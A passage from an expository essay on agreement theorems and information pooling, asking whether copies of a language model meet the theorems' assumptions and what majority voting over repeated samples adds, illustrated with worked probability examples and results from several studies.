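If three agents each contribute 2 to a prior of −2, the answer is 94% when ρ is 0, 67% when ρ is 0.5, and 50% when ρ is 1, because then all three are in effect reading the same test.

### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, borrow two terms from the economics of goods to describe cases between the two extremes. Pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. In their example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense) tend to be complements. Neither is much help in predicting rain by itself, but rain is much more likely when the two are close.

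The value of evidence here is how much it improves a decision or a prediction. One measure for predictions is the drop in expected squared error, where the error is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). For the faulty machine, the expected squared error is 0.160 with the prior alone, 0.118 after one test and 0.085 after two. The second test helps less than the first, so the tests are substitutes. For the two coins, the expected squared error is 0.25 before seeing either coin, still 0.25 after seeing one, and 0 after seeing both, so the coins are complements.

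Whether evidence has diminishing returns depends on the decision it informs. Chen and Waggoner found that, outside trivial cases, no evidence has diminishing returns for every decision.

Complements don't always prevent pooling. Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether at least one of their coins shows heads. By the same measure, seeing the first coin lowers the expected squared error by 0.06 and seeing the second lowers it by a further 0.125, so the coins are complements again. But Alice states a probability of 1 if she has heads and 1/2 if she has tails, which reveals her coin, and Bob then knows the answer.

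### When agreement implies accuracy

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that if two agents' observations are substitutes in a strong enough sense, whenever the agents agree, their answers are close to the one they would give if they knew both sets of observations.

The basic definition of substitutes isn't strong enough, as one of their examples shows. Alice and Bob both see the same coin, and each also gets a private bit, 0 or 1. If the coin lands heads, the bits match 90% of the time, and if it lands tails, they differ 90% of the time. Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the bits differ. Both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails, so they always agree, although their two bits together determine the answer.

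Overall, this evidence has diminishing returns. Alice's evidence lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, and Bob's then removes the remaining 0.09. But the first improvement comes entirely from the coin, which both of them saw. To someone who already knows how the coin landed, the private bits are complements, much like the original two coins.

Frongillo and colleagues therefore require diminishing returns at every point in a conversation. What the agents have said so far narrows Alice's possible observations to a set S and Bob's to a set T. Their condition, called rectangle substitutes, is that for every possible S and T, learning exactly what Alice saw helps someone who already knows Bob's observation no more than it helps an outsider who knows only that the observations lie in S and T. The two tests on the machine satisfy this condition.

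Under this condition, agents who agree exactly have reached the full-information answer, however they came to agree. If they agree only approximately, with a mean squared gap between their estimates of at most 4ε, then each agent's mean squared distance from the full-information answer is at most 10ε^(1/3).

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If Alice and Bob nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's estimate is in. If he did hear it, then by the substitutes condition, learning the rest of what Alice saw would move his estimate no more, on average, than that of an outsider who also knew the interval. But the outsider's estimate would move only within that short interval. So nothing Alice knows could move Bob's estimate far, and it must already be close to the full-information answer.

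This guarantee is useful only when the estimates are very close to each other. To ensure that they are typically within 0.1 of the full-information answer, the typical gap between them has to be about 0.00006. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because the squared error can't exceed 1.

Agents whose evidence meets the condition need only a short conversation. If they exchange their initial estimates, rounded to the nearest 0.01, and update correctly, both will typically be within 0.01 of the full-information answer. Once they are near agreement, they also stay near it. Other agents may agree closely for many steps and then suddenly disagree.

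The condition doesn't have to hold perfectly. If it fails by an average of at most δ, measured in squared error, the bound on the agents' inaccuracy rises by δ. Frongillo and colleagues cite Ostrovsky's work on markets, which gives a related condition for prices to contain everything traders know.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove a similar result for any number of agents whose observations are independent given the truth. They measure the value of evidence in bits, by how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer. Under their assumption, the agents' combined evidence is worth at most the sum of what each agent's evidence is worth alone. If a conversation reaches a point where no agent's remaining private evidence is worth more than ε bits, the unshared evidence of all n agents is worth at most nε bits in total. For 100 agents with at most 0.001 bits each, that is 0.1 bits. This bound doesn't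 hold for the two coins, where each coin is worth 0 bits alone but the pair is worth 1 bit.

### Calibration in place of a known prior

All these results assume that the agents know the correct prior and can reason perfectly from it. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a condition that ordinary learning algorithms can satisfy.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new case each day. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns stating their estimates until these are within ε of each other, and then both learn the true outcome.

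The condition is called conversation calibration. On the days when the doctor says 40% in a certain round and the model replies 60%, the event should happen 60% of the time. The same should be true for every other pair of numbers and every round, and the doctor's replies must meet the same standard. Each party only has to be right on average given its own latest estimate and the one it is replying to, whereas a perfect Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the entire conversation. There are far fewer pairs of estimates to learn about than possible conversations.

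If both parties meet the condition, then over enough days, their estimates come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Aaronson's bound for perfect Bayesians has the same form and rests on similar reasoning. Each calibrated reply lowers the average squared error by the average squared gap between that reply and the previous estimate, so longer conversations bring larger gains in accuracy.

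Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for converting any predictive model into one that meets the condition, whoever it is talking to. The result also extends to groups if one member is calibrated with each of the others and each of them is calibrated with it.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the parties pool what they know. If Alice and Bob each toss a coin every day and always give a probability of 1/2 that the two coins match, they are perfectly calibrated, because the coins match half the time. But they haven't pooled their results, which together would tell them whether the coins match.

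A later paper, *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), compares the final predictions with the best rule in some chosen class, where the rules can use both parties' evidence. For example, the class might contain every linear rule whose weights stay within some limit. A linear rule gives each measurement a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Their guarantee depends on a weak learning condition. Whenever some joint rule predicts better than a constant guess, a rule that uses only Alice's evidence or only Bob's must also do at least slightly better than a constant guess. Linear rules satisfy this condition. If a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's measurements helps predict the outcome, then Alice's part of the sum or Bob's part must be correlated with the outcome, so that part is useful by itself. It may be only slightly useful, since a joint improvement of γ guarantees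 an individual improvement only of order γ². The rule "predict a match if the coins are the same" doesn't satisfy the condition, because neither coin alone helps predict the outcome.

The agents must also learn as much as they can from their own evidence. On the days when Alice makes a particular prediction in reply to a particular prediction of Bob's, no rule in her own class should have done better, and the same goes for Bob. Suppose a joint rule could do better than 30% on the days when they agree on 30%. By the weak learning condition, a rule that used only Alice's evidence or only Bob's could then also do better on those days. But each agent's predictions already do at least as well as every rule in that agent's class. No joint rule in the class can therefore beat their agreed predictions, except by an average margin that shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows.

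The weak learning condition is less demanding than the substitutes condition, and it covers some cases where the agents' evidence is complementary. Suppose Alice reads a person's weight from a scale that is off by an unknown amount, and Bob knows only the size of the scale's error that day. His information doesn't help him without hers, so his first estimate is the average weight of everyone who uses the scale. No formula for combining their first estimates could correct the error, because Bob's first estimate is the same every day. But once he hears Alice's estimate, he can work out what the scale showed and subtract the error. Collina and colleagues prove that conversation can be necessary in this way even when the best rules are all linear.

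The result carries over to perfect Bayesians with a correct shared prior. When they reach agreement by exchanging estimates, they are at least as accurate as the best linear rule that uses all their evidence and has the same limit on its weights. This is true for every prior. Frongillo and colleagues need the evidence to be substitutes, but they guarantee that the agents reach the full-information answer, which may be much better than any linear rule. In the two-coin example, the best linear rule is to say 1/2 every time, which Alice and Bob already do.

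## Do copies of a language model satisfy the theorems' assumptions?

The agents in these theorems start from a prior, update it on what they observe and announce a probability. The theorems apply to copies of a language model only if a copy's weights act like a prior, its answers change with its context as Bayes' rule requires, and other copies can work out its probability from its output.

### Identical weights and like-minded agents

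The weights define a function from contexts to probabilities of answers, and every copy uses the same function. Cave (1983) and Bacharach (1985) independently proved an agreement theorem for agents of roughly this kind. They replaced probabilities with decisions of any sort, and called agents like-minded if they would make the same decision given the same information. *Agreeing to Disagree: The Non-Probabilistic Case* (Samet, 2010) retells a story Aumann used to illustrate the idea, in which two detectives from the same police academy may have different evidence but would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence.

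The theorem also needs a version of the sure-thing principle. If an agent would make the same decision whichever of several mutually exclusive things it learned, it must also make that decision when it knows only that one of them is true. The proof then resembles Aumann's. Alice decides a in each of her cells within C, the set of states that defines common knowledge, so someone who knew only that the true state was in C would also decide a. Bob decides b in each of his cells within C, so the same person would decide b, and therefore a = b.

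Bayesian posteriors obey the sure-thing principle because a posterior given less information is an average of the posteriors given more, but other functions from contexts to answers may not obey it. Suppose a model answers "sound" whenever its context names a machine's room and "faulty" whenever its context names the maker. Alice and Bob are copies of this model. Alice's context names the room, and Bob's names the maker. Whichever machine someone picks, Alice says "sound" and Bob says "faulty". Both answers are common knowledge, yet the copies never agree, even though their weights are identical.

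The theorem also treats two pieces of information as the same if they leave the same set of states possible, regardless of wording. Konigsberg points out in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that a language model may give contradictory answers to differently phrased versions of one question. Copies are therefore like-minded when their contexts are identical, but may not be when their contexts give the same information in different words.

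In 1990, Moses and Nachum found a conceptual flaw in the theorem, which Tarbush (2013) explains in *Agreeing on decisions*. The theorem depends on what agents would decide with information they can never have. In the factory, Alice always learns the room. But the sure-thing principle requires her decision when she knows only that the machine is in one of the first two rooms, and like-mindedness requires her decision when she knows the maker but not the room. Neither case can occur. Imagining that she simply knows less doesn't fix this because, as Samet explains, an agent who doesn't know the room knows that she doesn't know it, and she wouldn't know that if she knew the room.

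Samet's repair compares two agents in the same state instead of one agent in two states. For example, detective Bob goes home at five, while Alice, who has all his evidence, keeps collecting more. If Bob learns her conclusion, he should adopt it, because he would have drawn the same conclusion from her evidence. Samet derives an agreement theorem from this principle, assuming it would still hold if another detective joined who knew no more than any of the others. Tarbush instead adds counterfactual states to the model, so that the principle concerns what an agent would do if it knew less.

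The flaw matters less for copies, because a developer can run the missing cases by giving a copy Bob's context, or a context that leaves out the room, and seeing what it answers. A developer can also test Samet's principle. If one copy's context contains everything in another's and more, the second copy should adopt the first one's answer when told it. Whether copies pass these tests has to be found by experiment, because identical weights don't guarantee it.

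### Is a system prompt evidence or a different prior?

Developers often give copies different system prompts, standing instructions that come before the task. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) treats these prompts as a way to manipulate a model's prior. One of its prompts tells the model to hold on to its initial beliefs, and another tells it to challenge them. One could instead count the system prompt as part of what the copy has observed, so that copies with different prompts still share a prior.

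If the developer tosses a coin to decide which copy receives the instruction "be sceptical about reported faults", the instruction is unrelated to the state of the machine. A Bayesian who knew about the toss would therefore give the same probability of a fault with or without the instruction. If the copies' answers differ, the instruction has acted like a different prior or a different way of weighing evidence. However, the statement in a prompt that the machine came from a bad batch is evidence if people are more likely to write this when it is true. Some prompts can both provide evidence and change how a copy weighs it. For example, "You are a safety inspector" changes how a copy weighs reports, but it may also suggest that something has gone wrong at the factory.

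Copies that know each other's prompts could in principle correct for them, as people do with a colleague they know is cautious. Without that knowledge, a copy would mistake the effect of another copy's instructions for information about the machine.

### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Even when the prompts are identical, the weights encode a prior only if the model's answers are consistent with one another in a specific way. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti gives the condition for observations whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. The model predicts exactly as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias would if and only if it gives every ordering of the same tosses the same probability.

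*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a consequence of this called the martingale property, which requires an agent's current estimate to equal the average of the estimates it expects to have later. For example, suppose the machine has a 20% chance of being faulty. A test has a 32% chance of flagging it, which would raise the probability of a fault to 50%, and a 68% chance of clearing it, which would lower the probability to 6%. The weighted average of these two estimates is 20%, the same as the prior.

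Falck and colleagues showed models 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them continue the series. The continuation contains no new information about the coin, so the proportion of heads shouldn't drift on average. Over 25 further tosses, most of the models behaved much as a Bayesian would, although GPT-4 often didn't. Departures from Bayesian behavior were more common over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The models are old by now, and long continuations are a harsh test, since a model that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

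A more recent experiment, reported in *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used ordinary multiple-choice questions. The small model Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and the researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given separately. The model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so the early drift violates the martingale property. Much the same applies when a copy reads another copy's answer to the same prompt.

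He and colleagues looked for violations in written reasoning. A second model read each step and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported a claim. They then calculated a score for whether the starting belief predicted the direction of later changes, which it shouldn't if the reasoner is Bayesian. When a single model reasoned step by step, high beliefs tended to rise and low ones to fall in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On questions of value, the average score was 0.10 per step, so two beliefs that started 50 points apart would move another 5 points apart. On forecasting questions, it was 0.04. The prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly changed the overall average. When two copies of one model argued opposite sides, the scores showed no clear pattern on forecasting questions, but all 18 were positive for decisions about academic papers, 11 of them significantly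 so.

He and colleagues also found that forecasts were less accurate in set-ups with scores further from zero, which suggests that much of the movement was not a correction. A positive score could still reflect some correction, because if a model's first answers are too close to 50%, moving away from 50% corrects them.

Other researchers have given models new evidence and compared how they update with Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models follow the rule more closely, across five families of models trained only to predict text. *BayesBench* (2026) finds that larger models are better at inferring a hidden quantity over several turns of conversation, and sometimes match the Bayesian answer. However, they don't reliably use what they have inferred to predict outcomes. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language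 Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models estimate the probability of guilt in a simulated trial. Their estimates correlate moderately with the Bayesian ones, and asking the models to update by Bayes' rule doesn't remove the discrepancies.

The most favourable result comes from *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), where GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods. This may have been an easy test, because in one experiment 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, which implies certainty whatever the prior. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other and matched a known correct posterior. They found that models generally violate Bayes' rule.

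Some violations harm pooling more than others. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models revise an answer when a user or a tool suggests another one. In effect, they raise the prior odds to some power before combining them with the new evidence. Bayes' rule requires a power of 1, but on arithmetic tasks the power was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models.

Suppose copies judged the faulty machine with a power of 0.5, so that the prior log-odds of −2 counted as −1. A copy that saw one flag would then report 1, or 67%, instead of 0, or 50%. If three copies with independent flags made this report, their reports would sum to 3, and the formula that counts the prior once would add 4 to get 7, or 99%. The correct answer is 4, or 94%. Anyone who knew the power could correct for it by subtracting −1 from each report and then adding the full prior once. This is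 easier with copies than with a mixture of different models, because copies share the habits their weights produce. But the power varies even within one model. It was larger when a user supplied the suggested value than when a tool returned the same value, so copies would also need to know how each of them had received its evidence.

### Do imperfect Bayesians have a reason to disagree?

In 2003, Robin Hanson studied agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the necessary computation. Each agent's estimate is the ideal estimate plus some error. Hanson proved that if such agents agree that their estimates meet certain simple consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree about an average error.

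An average error is taken over all possible states of the world, so it is the same whichever state is true. Nothing Alice has learned about the machine in front of her is relevant to it. So if she and Bob keep disagreeing, the underlying reason is a disagreement about how far to trust someone's reasoning, rather than private evidence about the machine.

People may have grounds to trust their own reasoning more than someone else's. A copy is less likely to have such grounds, because the other copy reasons with the same weights. It could still have some, for example if the other copy's context is so long that the other copy has probably missed something in it. The argument also doesn't rule out errors that both copies make.

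### Hearing answers instead of probabilities

Aumann's agents know each other's posteriors, but a copy usually gives only an answer sampled from the model's probabilities. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn, 2023) studies Bayesian agents who communicate through such samples. Each agent starts with a private observation. In every round, it sends its neighbours in a network a random sample from its current posterior, and they update on it.

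A single sample carries much less information than a probability. In Aumann's example of a coin with unknown bias, Alice has seen one head and Bob one tail. If Alice tells Bob that her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3, his probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose she instead samples her answer, saying "heads" with probability 2/3 and "tails" with probability 1/3. If Bob hears "heads", the odds that she saw a head double from 1/2 to 1, and his probability of heads on the next toss rises only to 3/8.

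But agents can learn from many samples over time. Deshpande and colleagues prove that if every agent is connected to every other, directly or through intermediaries, their posteriors all converge to the same one. If the private observations are also independent given the truth, then under mild conditions that shared posterior is the full-information posterior. To see why the agents must agree, suppose Alice's and Bob's posteriors settled at different values. Bob could learn Alice's by averaging her messages over a long time, and some mixture of the two would be more accurate than his own. That is impossible because his own posterior is already the most accurate estimate he can make from everything he has heard.

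Copies can pool information better by sampling their answers than by always giving the most likely one. Suppose a copy that has seen a clear test result gives the machine a 6% chance of a fault, and a copy that has seen no test gives it 20%. Both say "sound" every time if they always state the more likely option. If they sample instead, the first says "faulty" about once in 17 answers and the second about once in 5, so a listener can eventually tell them apart. In general, agents who announce only their best option eventually agree, but not necessarily on the full-information answer.

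All this assumes that listeners know how the speaker generates its messages. Deshpande and colleagues also analyse a pair of agents who each mistake the other's samples for new tosses of the coin, as a language model might if it took another model's output for an independent web page. The agents still converge, but each becomes certain of a particular value for the coin's bias, though they have seen only two real tosses between them. This value depends on chance, and with probability 1 it differs from the correct estimate.

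Deshpande and colleagues treat each model's training data as its private observation. Copies have the same training data, so only the parts of their contexts that they don't share can serve as private observations. A model also might not output "faulty" 20% of the time when the evidence in its context supports a 20% probability of a fault.

### Konigsberg's objection

Konigsberg argues that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models at all, mainly because they don't have beliefs, rather than because they update imperfectly. The beliefs of Aumann's agents are about the world, change in response to evidence and belong to someone for whom they mean something. A language model, in Konigsberg's view, instead has probabilities over sequences of tokens. It may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because this is a likely continuation of the text, without having assigned 70% to rain. When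 it changes its answer during a debate, it computes a new output from a longer input and doesn't revise a belief.

Konigsberg then argues that even if models had beliefs, two instances that receive the same prompt could not disagree in Aumann's sense, because such disagreement comes from private information and they have none. If their answers differ, the cause is random sampling. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement and concludes that it provides no evidence about the world, so debates and votes among models lack what makes disagreement between human experts valuable.

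The claim that copies have no private information is right when their prompts are identical, although one copy can still learn from another's reasoning, as with the factors of 8,051. Konigsberg accepts that drawing several outputs can help to find a correct answer, but regards this as search. The claim is wrong for copies with different contexts, because each may have read something about the world that the other hasn't. Disagreement between such copies would fit Konigsberg's own definition of genuine disagreement, in which agents share a prior and condition it on different observations.

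The claim that models lack beliefs is harder to judge, but the theorem requires less than Konigsberg suggests. Its proof uses only a number for each cell of a partition and the fact that these numbers average correctly. An agent can either revise a stored belief or recalculate everything from the prior and all the evidence, since both methods give the same posterior. The agent also doesn't need a stake in the outcome. Cave's and Bacharach's version refers only to decisions, not beliefs.

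On a functional account, a system believes something if it has a state that responds to evidence and guides what it says and does in the right way. Konigsberg anticipates a reply along these lines, based on research that found that models' internal activity tracks whether statements are true. Konigsberg answers that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. But someone can still combine the readings of two thermometers to get a better estimate of the temperature if they know how the readings relate to it.

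Konigsberg's stronger point is that training and random generation can make what a model writes differ from what it represents internally, so it is unclear which number should count as a copy's posterior. Kim and colleagues use the model's probabilities for the answer options, while He and colleagues use the confidence that a reader would infer from the text. Others ask the model for a percentage. If these figures differ, a copy may satisfy the theorem's conditions by one measure and not by another. This is a serious practical problem, but researchers can investigate it experimentally without first settling whether models have beliefs.

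### Could the answers come from one prior?

Suppose someone records the probabilities that two copies give for thousands of machines, without knowing what either copy has read. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check whether two Bayesians with a common prior could have produced those pairs of probabilities.

Suppose Alice assigns a 60% probability of a fault and Bob 40% on half of the machines, and they swap on the other half. Each averages 50%, as the martingale property requires for a prior of 50%. Whenever Alice is at 60%, a mediator buys a ticket from Bob for $0.40 that pays $1 if the machine is faulty, and sells it to Alice for $0.60. Each agent considers its own trade fair, so if they were Bayesians with a common prior, the mediator's expected profit would be zero. But the mediator makes $0.20 every time,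 so no common prior can produce these probabilities.

In general, the mediator chooses a set of probabilities at which to sell to Alice and a set at which to buy from Bob. A mediator who sells a ticket without having bought one may have to pay up to $1 to honour it. The figures are consistent with a common prior if and only if no such strategy, in either direction, makes a profit on average even when every unmatched ticket costs the full $1. Arieli and colleagues credit the theorem to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995). With more than two agents, the mediator must also be able to trade fractions of a ticket.

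The correlation between the copies' answers is not enough to show whether they could come from a common prior, because posteriors can move in opposite directions even under one. In one of Arieli and colleagues' examples, Bob is at 50% or 100% when Alice is at 25%, and at 50% or 0% when she is at 75%. Their covariance is −1/32, the lowest that a prior of 50% allows. In the example of 60% and 40%, the covariance is only −1/100, but those figures are impossible under a common prior.

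An experimenter can run this test on copies of a language model without knowing their contexts or the correct answers. But the test assumes that cases turn up as often as the prior predicts, so copies that share a mistaken prior could fail it. The experimenter could avoid this by simulating the machines and telling every copy the true frequencies. The experimenter should also choose the trades using one half of the cases and test them on the other half, since a search through enough strategies will find one that made money by luck. If the copies passed, some common prior could have produced their answers, but that prior might not be accurate.

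## What does sampling the same model many times add?

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same prompt and take a vote. Voting often makes the answers more accurate, even though the copies have no private observations and so, by the standards of the agreement theorems, have nothing to pool.

### How self-consistency works

The standard method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The prompt contains worked examples that lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A program samples many responses at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies, then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common answer. The method needs no extra training, but it works only for answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or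 option letters.

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 responses to each question and compared the vote with a single response made by picking the most likely token at every step. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The vote can beat the single response because the most likely line of reasoning doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose one line of reasoning has a probability of 30% and leads to 14, while four others have a probability of 15% each and all lead to 18. Picking the most likely line gives 14, but 18 has a total probability of 60%, so it will probably win a vote.

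Wang and colleagues expected responses with correct reasoning to reach the same answer more often than responses with incorrect reasoning. This is plausible in arithmetic, where there are many ways to go wrong. Forgetting to carry a digit and misreading the question usually lead to different numbers, so neither wrong answer gets many votes.

### Why a large vote returns the most frequent answer

With the prompt, weights and settings fixed, each response is an independent draw from the same distribution over answers. As the number of responses grows, each answer's share approaches its probability, and the vote settles on the most probable answer, called the mode.

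Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 25% of its responses are wrong answers that never match each other. If ties are broken at random, voting gives the following results:

| Number of samples | Chance that the right answer appears at least once | Chance that the vote returns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
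| 7 | 95% | 44% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 28% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3% |

A small vote helps because it eliminates the scattered answers and leaves the two most common answers with similar chances of winning. A larger vote reliably picks the most common answer, which is wrong in this case. If the two percentages were swapped, so that the right answer had 40%, a vote of 1,000 samples would be correct 97% of the time.

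Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on how quickly this happens. If the leading wrong answer has probability u and the right answer has probability v, the chance that a vote of b samples returns the right answer is at most

(1 − (√u − √v)²)ᵇ.

This bound halves with every 415 or so extra samples for 40% and 35%, and with every six for 60% and 20%. When the right answer is the most likely one, the same formula with the roles reversed limits how often it loses to its closest rival. Voting therefore removes the randomness of sampling exponentially fast, whether or not the model's most likely answer is correct.

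As a model is sampled more times, the accuracy of a vote among its answers approaches the share of questions on which its most frequent answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. To measure it, they sampled a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, 256 times on each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and then hardly improved, although the right answer appeared among the samples for 88% of the problems.

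The right answer can win the vote with less than half of the samples, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. In the same data, the right answer had more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, and the rest of the vote's successes came from problems where it had less than half.

Bay and Yearick also checked whether repeated runs behave like independent draws. Across five separate sessions, the model's success rate on a given problem varied barely more than it would by chance. Even when runs on any one question are independent, copies' errors are correlated across many questions because the copies all tend to fail on the same ones.

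### Jurors who have all seen the same evidence

The best-known argument for large votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. If each juror is right with the same probability, above 50%, and the jurors' votes are independent given the truth, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that most juries don't meet the independence condition, because the jurors all hear the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair will mislead them all. Someone who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh will probably vote to acquit too. The votes are therefore independent only given the evidence, not given the truth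 alone.

In their model, each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. A larger jury averages out mistakes in interpretation but can't correct misleading evidence, so as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

For example, suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases, and each juror reads it as the ideal observer would 70% of the time. A juror can be right by reading good evidence well or by misreading misleading evidence, so the chance is

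0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

If 101 jurors were each right 66% of the time on separate, independent evidence, their majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but with shared evidence it is right only 90% of the time, and adding jurors doesn't improve that. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, and the evidence is equally reliable in both cases, even a unanimous vote by a thousand jurors makes guilt only 90% likely.

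Copies with identical contexts are like these jurors, with the context as the evidence. But copies can do worse than the jurors. Dietrich and List assume that each juror tends towards the ideal interpretation of any evidence, whereas a model may tend to misread a particular question, and every copy shares that tendency. A large vote therefore reaches the full-information answer only on questions where that answer is also the model's most frequent one.

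### What a new sample can contain

An ideal reasoner who knew the prompt, the weights and the sampling settings could calculate the probability of every possible response before the model produced one. A new sample adds only the outcome of some random numbers. Those numbers are unrelated to whether the machine in the question is faulty, so the sample shouldn't change the reasoner's estimate.

Someone who hasn't seen the model's context can learn what it contains from sampled responses, but a thousand responses based on the same flag provide no more evidence than the flag itself.

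Neither real users nor the model in a single pass can do the ideal reasoner's calculation, so a new sample can contain reasoning that nobody has yet carried out. This makes voting useful in arithmetic, where each response is another attempt to work out the answer.

No amount of reasoning or sampling can recover a fact that is in neither the context nor the weights. If someone asks for the serial number of a machine that appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, every sample is a guess, and a vote among a thousand copies returns only the model's most probable guess.

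Many questions fall between these cases, because a model may know a fact but recall it in only some responses. Wang and colleagues found that voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K but only 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The gain was 6.3 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Gains on CommonsenseQA also varied by model, with an older version of GPT-3 improving by 8.3 points.

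Voting also makes poor use of the copies' reasoning, because it counts only their conclusions. Suppose nine of ten copies say that 8,051 is prime, and one finds that it is 83 × 97. The majority answer is "prime", even though the tenth response contains a proof that it isn't. Someone who could check each response would choose the tenth. In code and formal mathematics, where programs can often do the checking, more samples keep helping as long as they produce new correct answers. Copies could also read one another's reasoning, as they do in debate.

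Even a perfect checker can't pick the right answer if none of the samples contain it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 recent contest maths questions and took each majority vote over 16 samples. The votes were right 78% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases.

Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the votes with eight further responses from the same model, replacing the original answer if enough of the new ones agreed on a different one. When the responses used ordinary reasoning, they rarely changed the answer, and never did when at least seven of the eight had to agree. Ma and Zhang also had each model write eight programs to solve the problem and ran them. When at least six programs had to agree, their answers corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced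 none. The programs contained no new observations either, but a computer can search thousands of cases without the slips that a model makes in prose. Ma and Zhang caution that their comparison doesn't establish that running the code caused the improvement.

### How often do copies agree on a wrong answer?

People often take agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is correct. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* with 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected. The students tested three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model family from April 2025, and each student sampled 50 responses per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a maths contest where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

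Agreement among a model's samples was a positive but weak sign of correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Samples from the full GPT-4.1 model agreed most. On 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini with instructions to reason step by step, the figure was 28%.

The last column below shows how much strong agreement should change the odds that the vote is right. It divides the odds of a correct vote when agreement is strong by the odds over all questions.

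| Model on GPQA Diamond | Vote right overall | Vote right when at least 80% of samples agree | Factor by which agreement multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |

In every row, agreement among many samples was weaker evidence than a single flag on the faulty machine, which multiplied the odds by 4. The Claude figures are less precise because they come from a smaller check of 48 questions with 10 samples each. The two rows for GPT-4.1 mini come from students who tested it both ways.

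Some of the agreement reflected the order of the options more than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most frequent answer had the same content under every order on only 35% of them, compared with 56% for the full model. Both models also avoided option D, whatever it contained. Copies that all see the options in the same order share this bias, so a vote reinforces it. The error rates may be somewhat too high, because a few of the questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer recorded.

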